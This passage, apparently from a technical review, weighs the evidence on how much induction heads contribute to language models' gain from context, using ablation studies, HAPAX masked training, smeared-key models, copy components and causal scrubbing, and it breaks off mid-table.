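Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of heads from each of 12 models. They used 26 tasks to identify FV heads and a separate 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, so that a head would not look important just because it was selected on the same tasks. Removing the top-scoring FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing the top-scoring induction heads, which in turn lowered it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads converged. The two lists also overlapped more, so much of this convergence could come from removing the same heads.

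In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Zeroing the heads or substituting the output of another random head led to the same overall conclusion. In the smallest model, however, with 70 million parameters, removing either type of head had a similar effect.

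This seems to contradict Crosbie and Shutova. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the earlier effects came from heads that perform both functions, which may be part of the reason. But the 1 per cent ablation of Llama-3-8B removed only ten heads, and few heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models scored near the top on both measures, so one or two shared heads would have to account for most of a 32-point drop.

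The tasks probably matter too. Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks are extractive, whereas Yin and Steinhardt took most of theirs from Todd and colleagues' collection, which includes many abstractive ones. The obvious test would be to repeat the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while leaving the top FV heads intact.

Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts and found the opposite result in all but the smaller models. Induction heads mattered more than FV heads, by a margin that shrank as model size increased. This gives the 2022 claim limited support. The shrinking margin might mean that induction heads contribute less as models grow, that FV heads contribute more, or that larger models have more spare heads for copying. The ablations do not distinguish between these possibilities. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, roughly half the size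 of the largest 2022 model.

The causal evidence from small models is less consistent than the 2022 results alone suggest. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads. The 2022 ablations, however, showed the strongest effects in small models, including those with MLPs. The random control may partly explain the discrepancy. Removing 20 per cent of the heads from a 48-head model means removing nine or ten, and a random selection of that size could easily include one of the model's few induction heads. The exclusion rule and the use of mean ablation may also have weakened the effect.

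### Repeating a list

Induction heads should matter most for exact copying. Bajaj and colleagues showed language models lists of 14 letters, each followed by the same letters in the same order, and asked them to repeat a new list. The intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced the correct next letter with probability 0.98. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores reduced this to 0.28, while removing 50 other heads at random reduced it only to 0.90. Removing 100 heads reduced it to 0.12 for the highest-scoring heads and 0.21 for the random ones. Since random removal also disrupted copying at that point, the 100-head comparison is weak evidence about induction.

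Some of the other results were less clear. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads (0.46 against 0.54). The ranking of heads by induction score is also open to doubt. Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 per cent of heads reached 0.3 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. The two scores are therefore very unlikely to measure the same thing.

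In a second experiment, the models read 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. The researchers measured the probability that the models gave to the word that had followed it the first time. Removing 100 high-scoring heads from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral lowered this probability from about 0.043 to 0.014, whereas removing 100 random heads raised it to 0.069. Random removal raised it in seven of the eight models. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally counteract copying, which would fit Wang's finding of opposing heads.

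Damage to different abilities is hard to compare. Saldaña Ulloa tried to test whether ablations damage a model's ability to judge text separately from its ability to produce text, but abandoned the attempt. A few ablations did so much damage that a standardised difference between the two kinds of damage mostly reflected whichever was larger. Researchers who claim that one type of head matters more for few-shot accuracy and another for loss avoid this problem only if they compare the heads on each measure separately, as Yin and Steinhardt did. Saldaña Ulloa also found that removing the induction circuit did not reduce a measure of sensitivity to word forms, which was 101 per cent of its original value afterwards.

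### Loss by position in models with 3 billion parameters

The most detailed ablation study measuring loss on ordinary text is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026). It compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was a standard dense model with 36 layers. Another began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its middle four. The last had 28 distinct layers but ran eight of them twice, making 36 steps.

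The researchers followed Yin and Steinhardt's method, removing 1 to 20 per cent of heads with exclusion. They replaced each removed head's output at every position with its average on natural text, then measured loss on 10,000 long documents. To reduce noise, they averaged the losses at positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510 instead of relying on single positions. They measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

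The few-shot tests replaced a head's output only at the end of the prompt and while the model wrote its answer. The head's output at earlier positions, such as those in the examples, stayed the same. These tests may therefore understate how much few-shot learning depends on either type of head.

All three models showed the split that Yin and Steinhardt had found, with FV heads mattering more for few-shot performance and induction heads mattering more for the token-loss difference. The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the dense model did, by both measures, but this showed only when the team removed larger numbers of heads. Redundancy could explain why, since ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descend from two heads in the original four layers, and such near-copies might compensate for one another until most are removed.

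The team also removed 9 per cent of heads, or about 50 out of 576, and plotted the rise in loss at each position over a context of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised the loss on early tokens more than removing induction heads did. The effect of removing FV heads then largely levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing. Removing induction heads eventually raised the loss more in the grown and looped models, but in the dense model removing FV heads still raised it more late in the context.

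The dense model therefore gives two answers. Judged by the token-loss difference, induction heads matter more, but judged by the loss on late tokens, FV heads do. There is no contradiction, because the token-loss difference measures the slope of the loss curve and ignores its level. The following invented numbers show the same pattern:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
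|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Induction heads | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Removing induction heads reduces the token-loss difference four times as much as removing FV heads does, although removing FV heads raises the loss at token 500 nearly twice as much. Removing FV heads raises the loss almost as much at token 50 as at token 500, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels most of the increase.

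Even without ablation, a steeper slope does not imply a lower level. From token 50 onwards, the looped model's loss fell further than the dense model's but was still higher at the end of the context. In all three models, the token-loss difference also shrank during training because prediction improved more for early tokens than for late ones, whereas in the 2022 models the difference stayed constant at 0.4 nats. A shrinking token-loss difference can therefore accompany better prediction at both positions.

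The 2022 claim is about the gain from context, so slope is the right measure for it. By this measure, induction heads matter more than FV heads, even in the dense model. This is some evidence for the claim, but it comes from one training run per model, and induction heads could matter more than FV heads without supplying most of the gain.

The flat curve is also compatible with FV heads helping the model use long contexts. For example, removing them might raise the loss at token 50 by 0.3 nats because the model loses general knowledge, which it can recover from the text by token 500. If the removal also raised the loss at token 500 by 0.3 nats because the model lost longer-range information, the token-loss difference would stay the same.

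## Changing training or architecture so that copying is easier or harder to learn

Ablation tests what a trained model relies on, which may differ from what it needed during training. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that function-vector heads start out as induction heads. If so, and if they later work without any induction heads, ablating induction heads at the end of training would do little harm, even though the model could not have learned few-shot tasks without them. Conversely, if the rest of a network has adapted to its induction heads, removing them may ruin an ability that would have developed just as well without them.

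To find out whether other in-context abilities need copying to develop, researchers have to train another model in which copying is harder to learn and see which abilities still appear. If an ability appears without copying, copying isn't necessary for it. But the experiment doesn't show how ordinary models acquire that ability, and they may still do so through copying because that is quicker.

### Copying within a single layer

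The 2022 study went in the other direction and made copying easier. An ordinary transformer needs two layers to match the current token against the token *before* each earlier position. Olsson and colleagues built "smeared key" models that can do it in one. Each head h has an extra trainable number α_h and blends its key at every position with the key at the previous position:

k̃_j = σ(α_h) k_j + (1 − σ(α_h)) k_{j−1}

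The function σ maps α_h to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α_h) = 1, the head is ordinary. As σ(α_h) falls, the key contains more information about the preceding token.

Take "Dursleys" again, split into "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the query for "urs" scores 10 against the key of "urs" and 0 against any other key, and σ(α_h) is 0.3. When the head attends from the second "urs", the first "leys" scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, because 70% of its blended key comes from the "urs" before it. Each "urs" scores only 0.3 × 10 = 3. The head therefore gives "leys" e⁴, or about 55, times as much attention as either "urs", and it can copy "leys" without help from an earlier layer.

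If induction heads cause the jump in the token-loss difference, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump, and deeper models with smeared keys might show it earlier. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the jump might come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models, which otherwise never gain much from longer context, did show the jump with smeared keys. Models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual.

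This result weakens the objection that the jump comes from learning to combine heads across layers in general. A one-layer model with smeared keys cannot combine heads across layers, but it can still show the jump. However, smeared keys allow more than induction. For example, a head could learn to attend to "York" only where "New" comes before it, so some of the one-layer gain may come from rules about particular pairs of words.

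Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain from context, meaning that they are enough to produce it. A large model may have much more than this minimum. It can form induction heads with or without smeared keys, so smearing mainly affects when they form, and the experiment cannot show what dozens of further layers add later in training. The team rates this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

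### Suppressing the circuit directly

Şahin and colleagues tried to train a language model that was bad at copying by adding a penalty for prefix-matching attention to the training loss. Their first attempts failed. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model adapted to those sequences and went on copying in natural text. When they computed it on the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still repeat random tokens. Its heads had learned to attend one position further along and read the answer from there, presumably because a previous-token head had already copied it to that position.

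They also reset any head to random weights when its prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. With these resets, a model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's stored values for those heads, training stalled and prefix-matching scores rose in every head. Models tend to learn some way to copy as long as copying lowers the loss. The penalty experiment also shows that a model with low prefix-matching scores may still copy well.

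Clamping, which fixes chosen activations while the model trains, is a more controlled way to intervene on the circuit. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh and colleagues, 2024, cited by Şahin and colleagues) used clamping on synthetic tasks to see how the parts of an induction head affect the phase change. If supplying one part ready-made removes the delay before the phase change, then the delay came from learning that part. Smeared keys are a rough version of this, since they do the previous-token head's job from the start, and the phase change does come earlier. Clamping on a synthetic task can explain the timing of the phase change, but it can't measure how much induction heads contribute on ordinary text.

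### Removing the reward for copying

The method that worked leaves the text and the architecture alone. Şahin and colleagues call it HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It drops every copyable position from the training loss, meaning every position where repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the preceding token would give the right answer:

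L = −(1/|U|) Σ_{t∈U} ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here U is the set of unmasked positions. The model still reads the masked tokens as context, but the loss leaves out its predictions of them. The team trained models with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, of which the mask excluded 13.2 billion, or 31.7 per cent, from the loss.

Any model might get worse if it lost almost a third of its training targets, so the team trained a control model with the same number of masked positions in each context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had it predict the last of the 25.

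| Training | Accuracy on random repetition | Loss on held-out text, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

It therefore matters a great deal which positions are masked, but hardly at all how many. If the HAPAX model predicted all other tokens as well as the ordinary model did, its extra 1.09 nats of loss would come entirely from the 31.7 per cent of tokens that are copyable. That would be an average of about 3.4 extra nats per copyable token, which corresponds to giving the right answer about one-thirtieth of the probability the ordinary model gives it.

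Such a large penalty suggests that the model has learned to avoid repetition rather than just ignore it, which is what the HAPAX loss trains it to do. At every position that counts towards the loss, the correct token is one that has *not* followed the preceding token before. If "leys" has already followed "urs", giving "leys" any probability after the next "urs" can only raise the loss.

The results fit this. The HAPAX model got worse at continuing repeated natural passages as training went on. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the token to be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some prefix matching survived, perhaps partly because a model has to find an earlier continuation in order to avoid it. But only one head ever scored above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps.

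Şahin and colleagues offer another explanation for the surviving heads. Models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as assembling words from pieces, and later heads may use this information to match prefixes even when copying isn't rewarded. To test this, they took the output of layer 4 from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when the layer contained a strong previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is still a weak score, but it shows that some heads have some tendency to match prefixes before training.

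### Few-shot tasks without strong copying

The team then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct answer often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can score by repeating it. To prevent this, the team also ran a version of the test in which none of the examples had the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

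| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

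With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model was about as accurate overall as the ordinary model, and did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two differed significantly. When the examples did not contain the answer, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference.

The HAPAX model's accuracy can rise when the right answer is kept out of the few-shot examples. An aversion to repetition would be enough to produce that rise, so it does not show that HAPAX training makes models better at abstraction. The answers in a few-shot prompt usually follow the same separator, which makes the earlier answers exactly the tokens that HAPAX training teaches a model to avoid. When the right answer is kept out, all of those earlier answers are wrong. The effect is clearest in sentiment classification, where every example shown before a positive review is then labelled negative. Keeping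 the right answer out cut the ordinary model's accuracy on this task from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent and raised the HAPAX model's from 17.4 to 36.8 per cent.

Tasks in which answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, because keeping the answer out of the prompt changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model gave the correct past tense in 78.2 per cent of cases, against 55.3 for the ordinary model, and the correct plural in 76.6 per cent, against 63.9. These gaps may also somewhat overstate HAPAX's advantage, because an ordinary model can go wrong by repeating an earlier answer. But avoiding repetition could hardly produce such accuracy on its own. On most tasks, both models also became more accurate with five examples than with one, so both were learning something from the prompt.

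These results weaken the claim that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. The HAPAX model copied poorly but kept its abstractive abilities. It also developed FV heads, and ablating them still hurt abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. So FV heads can form without first being *strong* induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture could still hold in a weaker form, in which a little prefix matching is enough for FV heads to begin forming.

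Ordinary models may nevertheless use a different mechanism for the same ability. When Şahin and colleagues ablated previous-token heads, removing the top two brought the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually. The ordinary model apparently relied on the first half of the induction circuit for these tasks, even though a model with less incentive to copy could perform them while relying on it less.

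Accuracy fell sharply on extractive tasks, from 94.9 to 19.1 per cent when the task was to repeat the first of three words. The masking rule does not directly imply a drop this large. In "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", the answer "pen" has not followed a colon before, so the position is not copyable in the strict sense. HAPAX evidently weakens copying in general, either because different kinds of copying share components or because the model avoids repetition even outside the cases it was trained on.

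### The effect on the token-loss difference

The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In two additional runs of the ordinary model, it peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and settled at 0.42, close to the 2022 figure. In the corresponding HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning the model predicted late tokens worse than early ones.

This is good supporting evidence for the 2022 claim on the measure that claim is about. Masking only the copyable positions removed both the sudden jump and the overall gain, although the model kept most of its few-shot ability. However, the experiment does not single out induction heads, because masking also removes the reward for any other way of predicting a repeated pair, such as topic inference.

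The negative value also can't be used to estimate how much copying contributes, since it would imply a share above 100 per cent. The aversion to repetition probably explains why it is negative. Suppose a model has a loss of 7 nats on copyable tokens and 4 nats on others, regardless of position, and the copyable share rises from 20 per cent at token 50 to 33 per cent at token 500. Its average loss rises from 4.60 to 4.99 nats, so the token-loss difference is −0.39 nats. Part of the fall under HAPAX therefore comes from the aversion to repetition that the training instilled, as well as from the lost benefit of copying.

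On texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token was copyable, the HAPAX model had lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions, and its token-loss difference was similar or slightly higher. The gain from context on new material therefore doesn't require strong exact copying.

This comparison also favours HAPAX somewhat. An ordinary model doesn't know in advance whether the next token will be a repeat, so it has to set aside some probability for that case. If it sets aside 10 per cent at token 50 and 30 per cent at token 500, where there is more text to copy from, it loses 0.11 and 0.36 nats whenever the token turns out to be new. That alone would lower its token-loss difference on non-copyable tokens by 0.25 nats. A HAPAX model has no reason to set anything aside. (The percentages are invented, but any model that copies pays some such cost.)

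### What HAPAX leaves open

The most important limit of HAPAX is that it masks only exact repeats, so it still rewards fuzzy copying. The survival of abstractive abilities is therefore not evidence against the fuzzy-copying part of the 2022 hypothesis.

A stricter version of HAPAX partly tests this by also masking pairs of tokens with similar embeddings, which raises the masked share to 52.5 per cent. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 per cent with ordinary prompts, about half that of the ordinary model, and to 12.8 per cent when the answer was kept out of the prompt. The drop might mean that few-shot learning needs fuzzy copying, or only that the model lost more than half of its training targets. We can't tell which without a control that masks tokens at random at the same rate. Translation improved from 4.3 to 7.9 per cent, which is hard to explain if it depends on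 the near-exact copying that this version suppresses.

Exact copying did not disappear either. By the end of training, the HAPAX model repeated random sequences about a third as accurately as the ordinary model, and the stricter version about a ninth as accurately. An ability that needs only a little copying could therefore have developed in either HAPAX model. The random-masking control ran only to step 5,000, which was long enough to show the effect on copying, but abstractive abilities had barely begun to develop by then. When the answer was kept out of the examples in the additional runs, both models scored below 3 per cent until step 3,000.

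The main results come from one run per condition. Two additional runs, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed the same general pattern. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters did too. HAPAX scored 25.2 per cent on the abstractive tasks, against 23.0 for the ordinary model, and 30.3 against 18.4 with the answer kept out. Results for single tasks are less stable. On capitalising whole words, HAPAX scored 19 points below the ordinary model at 1 billion parameters but 8 points above it at 2.8 billion.

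Absolute accuracy was also low. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model gave the right antonym 0.7 per cent of the time and the right English translation of an Indonesian word 1 per cent of the time. Because it could barely do these tasks, results on them are little evidence of whether copying is needed. Much larger models do such tasks well, but nobody has trained one under HAPAX.

### Rewarding some repetitions more than others

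If HAPAX is right about the cause, giving copyable tokens *more* weight should strengthen induction heads. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried both directions on a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They did not choose the tokens by looking for repeated pairs. They estimated how each head would respond if a particular token counted for slightly more in the training data. For small changes, the relation is linear:

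dμ = χ dh

Here dh lists the changes in the weights of the tokens, and dμ the resulting changes in a measure of how tightly the loss constrains each head. The matrix χ holds the estimated responses. Inverting the relation gives the smallest reweighting that should produce a desired change in the heads:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which does the job of an inverse when χ is not square. The second-strongest pattern in χ linked the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pair, most strongly to later occurrences of rare biological terms.

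They then trained 16 models, four for each setting, in which the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

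Because the effect grows with the weight, this is strong evidence that predictable repetition in the training text causes induction heads to form. It is much weaker evidence about what the heads do for the model, because Wang and Murfet did not measure few-shot accuracy or loss by position. They compared average loss on ordinary text, using one model per setting. Loss was highest in the model without induction heads, but it was also higher in the models with weights of 2 and 4 than in the ordinary model, so their earlier and stronger heads did not make up for training on a distorted mix of tokens.

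The approach also needs far more computation than HAPAX, which only has to look for repeated pairs. Estimating the responses for this experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Removing the chosen tokens was not perfectly selective, since it also changed how heads responded to word endings and numbers.

### Adding synthetic repetition

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested whether extra practice at copying improves few-shot learning. The study compared models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with three runs per setting and the same amount of computation at each size. Some models trained only on natural text. The others also saw snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the original order, in reverse, or in either order at random. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural passages, and this share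 fell steadily to zero by the end.

The snippets brought no consistent benefit. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained with snippets averaged 24.3 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent for the model trained without them. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, with ten examples each, the model trained on natural text alone was clearly the best at that size. The snippets also made the models slightly worse at predicting natural text. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 14.1 to 14.9 (about 0.06 nats of loss), perhaps because the snippets replaced some of the natural text.

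In the two smaller sizes, the snippets worked as intended, and strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained on natural text alone had the higher early peak and 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with 6 in the best model with snippets. Few-shot results differed most clearly at this size, where the snippets did not strengthen induction heads, so the comparison can't show that stronger heads fail to help.

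The study also ablated the head with the highest induction score in each layer and, as a control, one random head per layer. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks, with the induction heads first and the random heads second.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With same-order snippets | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
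| With reversed snippets | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both kinds | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

The models trained on natural text alone lost the most accuracy at every size. The study concludes that their few-shot performance depends on a few important heads, while the snippets produce more redundant heads that can stand in for one another, much as near-copies might in the grown model. The distinction between having a mechanism and depending on it is useful, but the table supports it unevenly. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between induction heads and random heads is 10 points for natural text and 14 points for same-order snippets, so the ranking reverses when random heads are the baseline. A control that raises accuracy by 17 per cent in the smallest model also suggests considerable noise. The ablation did not spare FV heads, so some of the lost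 accuracy may come from removing those.

Natural text may already contain enough repetition. In the HAPAX training data, nearly a third of all positions were copyable, so a model gets plenty of practice at copying without any snippets. The study did not measure the token-loss difference, and its results bear more on few-shot learning than on the 2022 claim.

### Building copying into the model

*Copy-Paste Language Models*, from October 2026, takes copying out of the attention heads' hands. Its models have a separate component that points at earlier positions and proposes the tokens it finds there. The final prediction is a mixture:

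p(v) = (1 − λ) p_LM(v) + λ p_copy(v)

Here p_LM is the usual output, p_copy(v) is the total share of pointing that falls on earlier copies of token v, and λ is the weight the model gives to copying at that position. If the usual output gives "leys" a probability of 0.1, the copying component gives it 0.9 and λ is 0.6, the combined probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. The models learn when to copy through ordinary next-token training, without labels marking which tokens are repeats.

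At 1.7 billion parameters, these models formed far fewer induction heads than ordinary ones but gained more from context. On documents of 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, their perplexity kept falling and reached 6.5 to 7 by the end, while that of the ordinary models started to rise after about 1,000 tokens. A large gain from context therefore doesn't require many induction heads, provided that something else can do the copying. This counts against a claim about attention heads in particular, but it fits the idea that models gain a lot from copying.

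The new component also changes how the rest of the model learns, so the improvement does not cleanly measure what copying contributes. Prediction improved even on tokens for which the models hardly used the component. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to training signals reaching the rest of the network through the copying component, which loses less of them than the usual output layer does. When they blocked that path but kept the component, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes instead of tokens did not benefit at all. Their vocabulary is tiny, so their output layer is not a bottleneck for these signals.

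The copying component also raised the full-attention model's score on the few-shot part of LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, from 20.7 to 28.3. But the test used a length of 16,000 tokens, at which the ordinary model was already predicting badly, so the gain may reflect better handling of long documents more than better learning from examples.

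## Estimating a share and designing a decisive test

If ablating certain heads lowers performance, the trained model needs those heads, but the size of the drop doesn't measure their share of the gain from context. Heads that depend on each other can each seem to supply the whole gain, while self-repair makes a head's contribution look smaller than it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports self-repair on all kinds of training text, even when only one head is removed. Perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair comes from rescaling the model's vectors, and some comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

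### Dividing the credit

Suppose an experimenter measures the token-loss difference four times, with and without the copying heads and with and without the other candidates, such as FV heads and heads that track the topic. (The numbers are invented.)

| Components at work | Gain from context, in nats |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.40 |
| No copying heads | 0.15 |
| No other candidates | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

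Together, the copying heads and the other candidates account for 0.38 nats of the gain. Removing the copying heads first lowers the gain from 0.40 to 0.15 nats, so they seem to contribute 0.25 nats, or 66 per cent of the 0.38. If the other candidates are removed first, the gain falls to 0.30, and removing the copying heads then lowers it to 0.02, so the copying heads contribute 0.28 nats, or 74 per cent.

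Neither order is more correct, so we can average over both. This gives copying 0.265 nats, about 70 per cent of the total, and leaves 0.115 nats for the other candidates. The average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff, and its parts always add up to the total.

The order matters little here because the two groups overlap by only 0.03 nats. With more overlap, the average can hide a large difference between the orders. If the gain were 0.30 without copying heads and 0.35 without the others, copying would account for 26 per cent of the 0.38 nats in one order and 87 per cent in the other. The average, 57 per cent, would technically be "most" but would be uninformative. Anyone who reports a share should also give the range.

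The estimated share also depends on how the experimenter groups the components. Suppose the copying group consists of previous-token heads and induction heads, and removing either kind destroys copying completely. If the experimenter lists the two kinds separately instead of as one group, each gets about 34 per cent of the credit, so the share of "induction heads" halves even though the model has not changed.

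Most ablation studies remove copying heads first, from the intact model, which measures how much the model depends on them. Removing them last tests sufficiency by measuring how much they can contribute once the competing components are gone. There are several ways to run a sufficiency test.

### Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest

The most direct test keeps the proposed circuit and replaces the output of everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a test:

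- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to replace a part's whole output or only what it sends to particular later parts
- what to put in its place
- at which token positions to do this
- whether to start from the true text and destroy information, or start from an altered text and restore it
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

Of seven earlier studies they compared, no two had made the same six choices.

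Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The usual score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that survives:

100 × (F_Mary − F_John) / (M_Mary − M_John)

M is the intact model's logits, and F is the model's logits when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score is highly sensitive to methodological choices that seem insignificant. They conclude that the score reflects the experimenter's method as well as the circuit.

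This method is harder to apply to ordinary text than to the narrow task. Keeping only the copying heads and averaging out the rest would remove the model's grammar and general knowledge along with every rival way of using context. The model's loss would then be very high at both token 50 and token 500, and the difference between the two would mean little. A useful version has to remove only the information that the other components get from *distant* text.

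### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a circuit implies that many activations are irrelevant, so that they could come from a different text without changing what the model does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns this into a test. The experimenter makes all the swaps that the hypothesis permits and checks whether the behaviour survives. The usual score is

recovered = (L_base − L_scrubbed) / (L_base − L_intact)

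where L_base is the loss when the part under study receives an unrelated text.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which looked like induction heads. The experimenters used only positions where the current token was on a list of tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 at these positions. When the induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text, the loss rose to 0.213, so full recovery means reducing the loss by 0.053.

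In the textbook account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head copied, and its value only on the attended token. The experimenters tested these three claims one at a time and then together, and relaxed the account step by step. The table gives the percentage recovered.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
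| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| All first-layer heads matter, but only through their average attention to the current and previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Four first-layer heads also run exactly as normal for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| As in the third row, but for queries three heads act as if they always attended to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

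The textbook account explains only about a third of what induction heads do for a very small model, even on positions chosen to suit induction. The largest shortfall is in the query. Much of that shortfall disappears when the head can use the last three tokens, which fits with induction heads matching longer stretches of text, as in the soft matching that D'Angelo and colleagues describe.

These percentages are shares of the heads' effect, not of the gain from context. Showing that a *known* mechanism explains in-context learning requires both shares. If induction heads supplied 70 per cent of the gain in some model and the textbook mechanism explained 35 per cent of their effect, that mechanism would explain about a quarter of the gain.

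### What a recovery score can hide

A baseline with a very high loss inflates a hypothesis's score. If the intact loss is 2 nats, the baseline 6 and the scrubbed loss 3, the score is 75 per cent, although the scrubbed model typically gives the right token only about 37 per cent of the probability that the intact model gives it. Errors can also cancel in the average. If swaps lower the loss by 0.3 nats on half of the tokens and raise it by 0.3 on the other half, the average stays the same, so the hypothesis scores 100 per cent even though every prediction has changed.

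The test also doesn't penalize vagueness. A hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps, so it always gets a perfect score. In the table above, the hypothesis that recovers 91 per cent does so partly because it leaves four heads untouched, which is why the experimenters were unhappy with it. The hypothesis in the last row is more specific, though it recovers less.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three statistical tests instead of a single percentage. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. Independence requires that the model's performance without the circuit be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires that every connection in the circuit make a significant difference.

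The minimality test would catch a vague hypothesis, but the equivalence and independence tests fit this question less well. The cancelling errors just described would pass the equivalence test, since each side does better half the time. Even a perfect account of copying would probably fail the independence test on ordinary text, because a model without copying heads still predicts most easy tokens well. A simpler safeguard is to compare losses token by token and report the average *size* of the change as well as the average change.

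### Predictors that can only copy

One can also build a separate predictor that only copies, and measure its accuracy, without altering the model. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) built two such predictors in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*. Their exact copier finds the longest earlier passage that matches the end of the text and predicts whatever followed it. Their fuzzy copier also accepts similar passages, using a small transformer with three or four layers to measure similarity. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each predictor's first choice was right, on three collections of text with at most 1,024 tokens of context.

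| Predictor | BabyLM | FineWeb | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copier, GPT-2 tokens | 36.7 | 17.2 | 37.0 |
| Fuzzy copier, GPT-2 tokens | 41.1 | 25.2 | 38.7 |
| GPT-2 | 46.9 | 39.0 | 52.3 |
| Exact copier, Llama 2 tokens | 37.0 | 19.6 | 32.6 |
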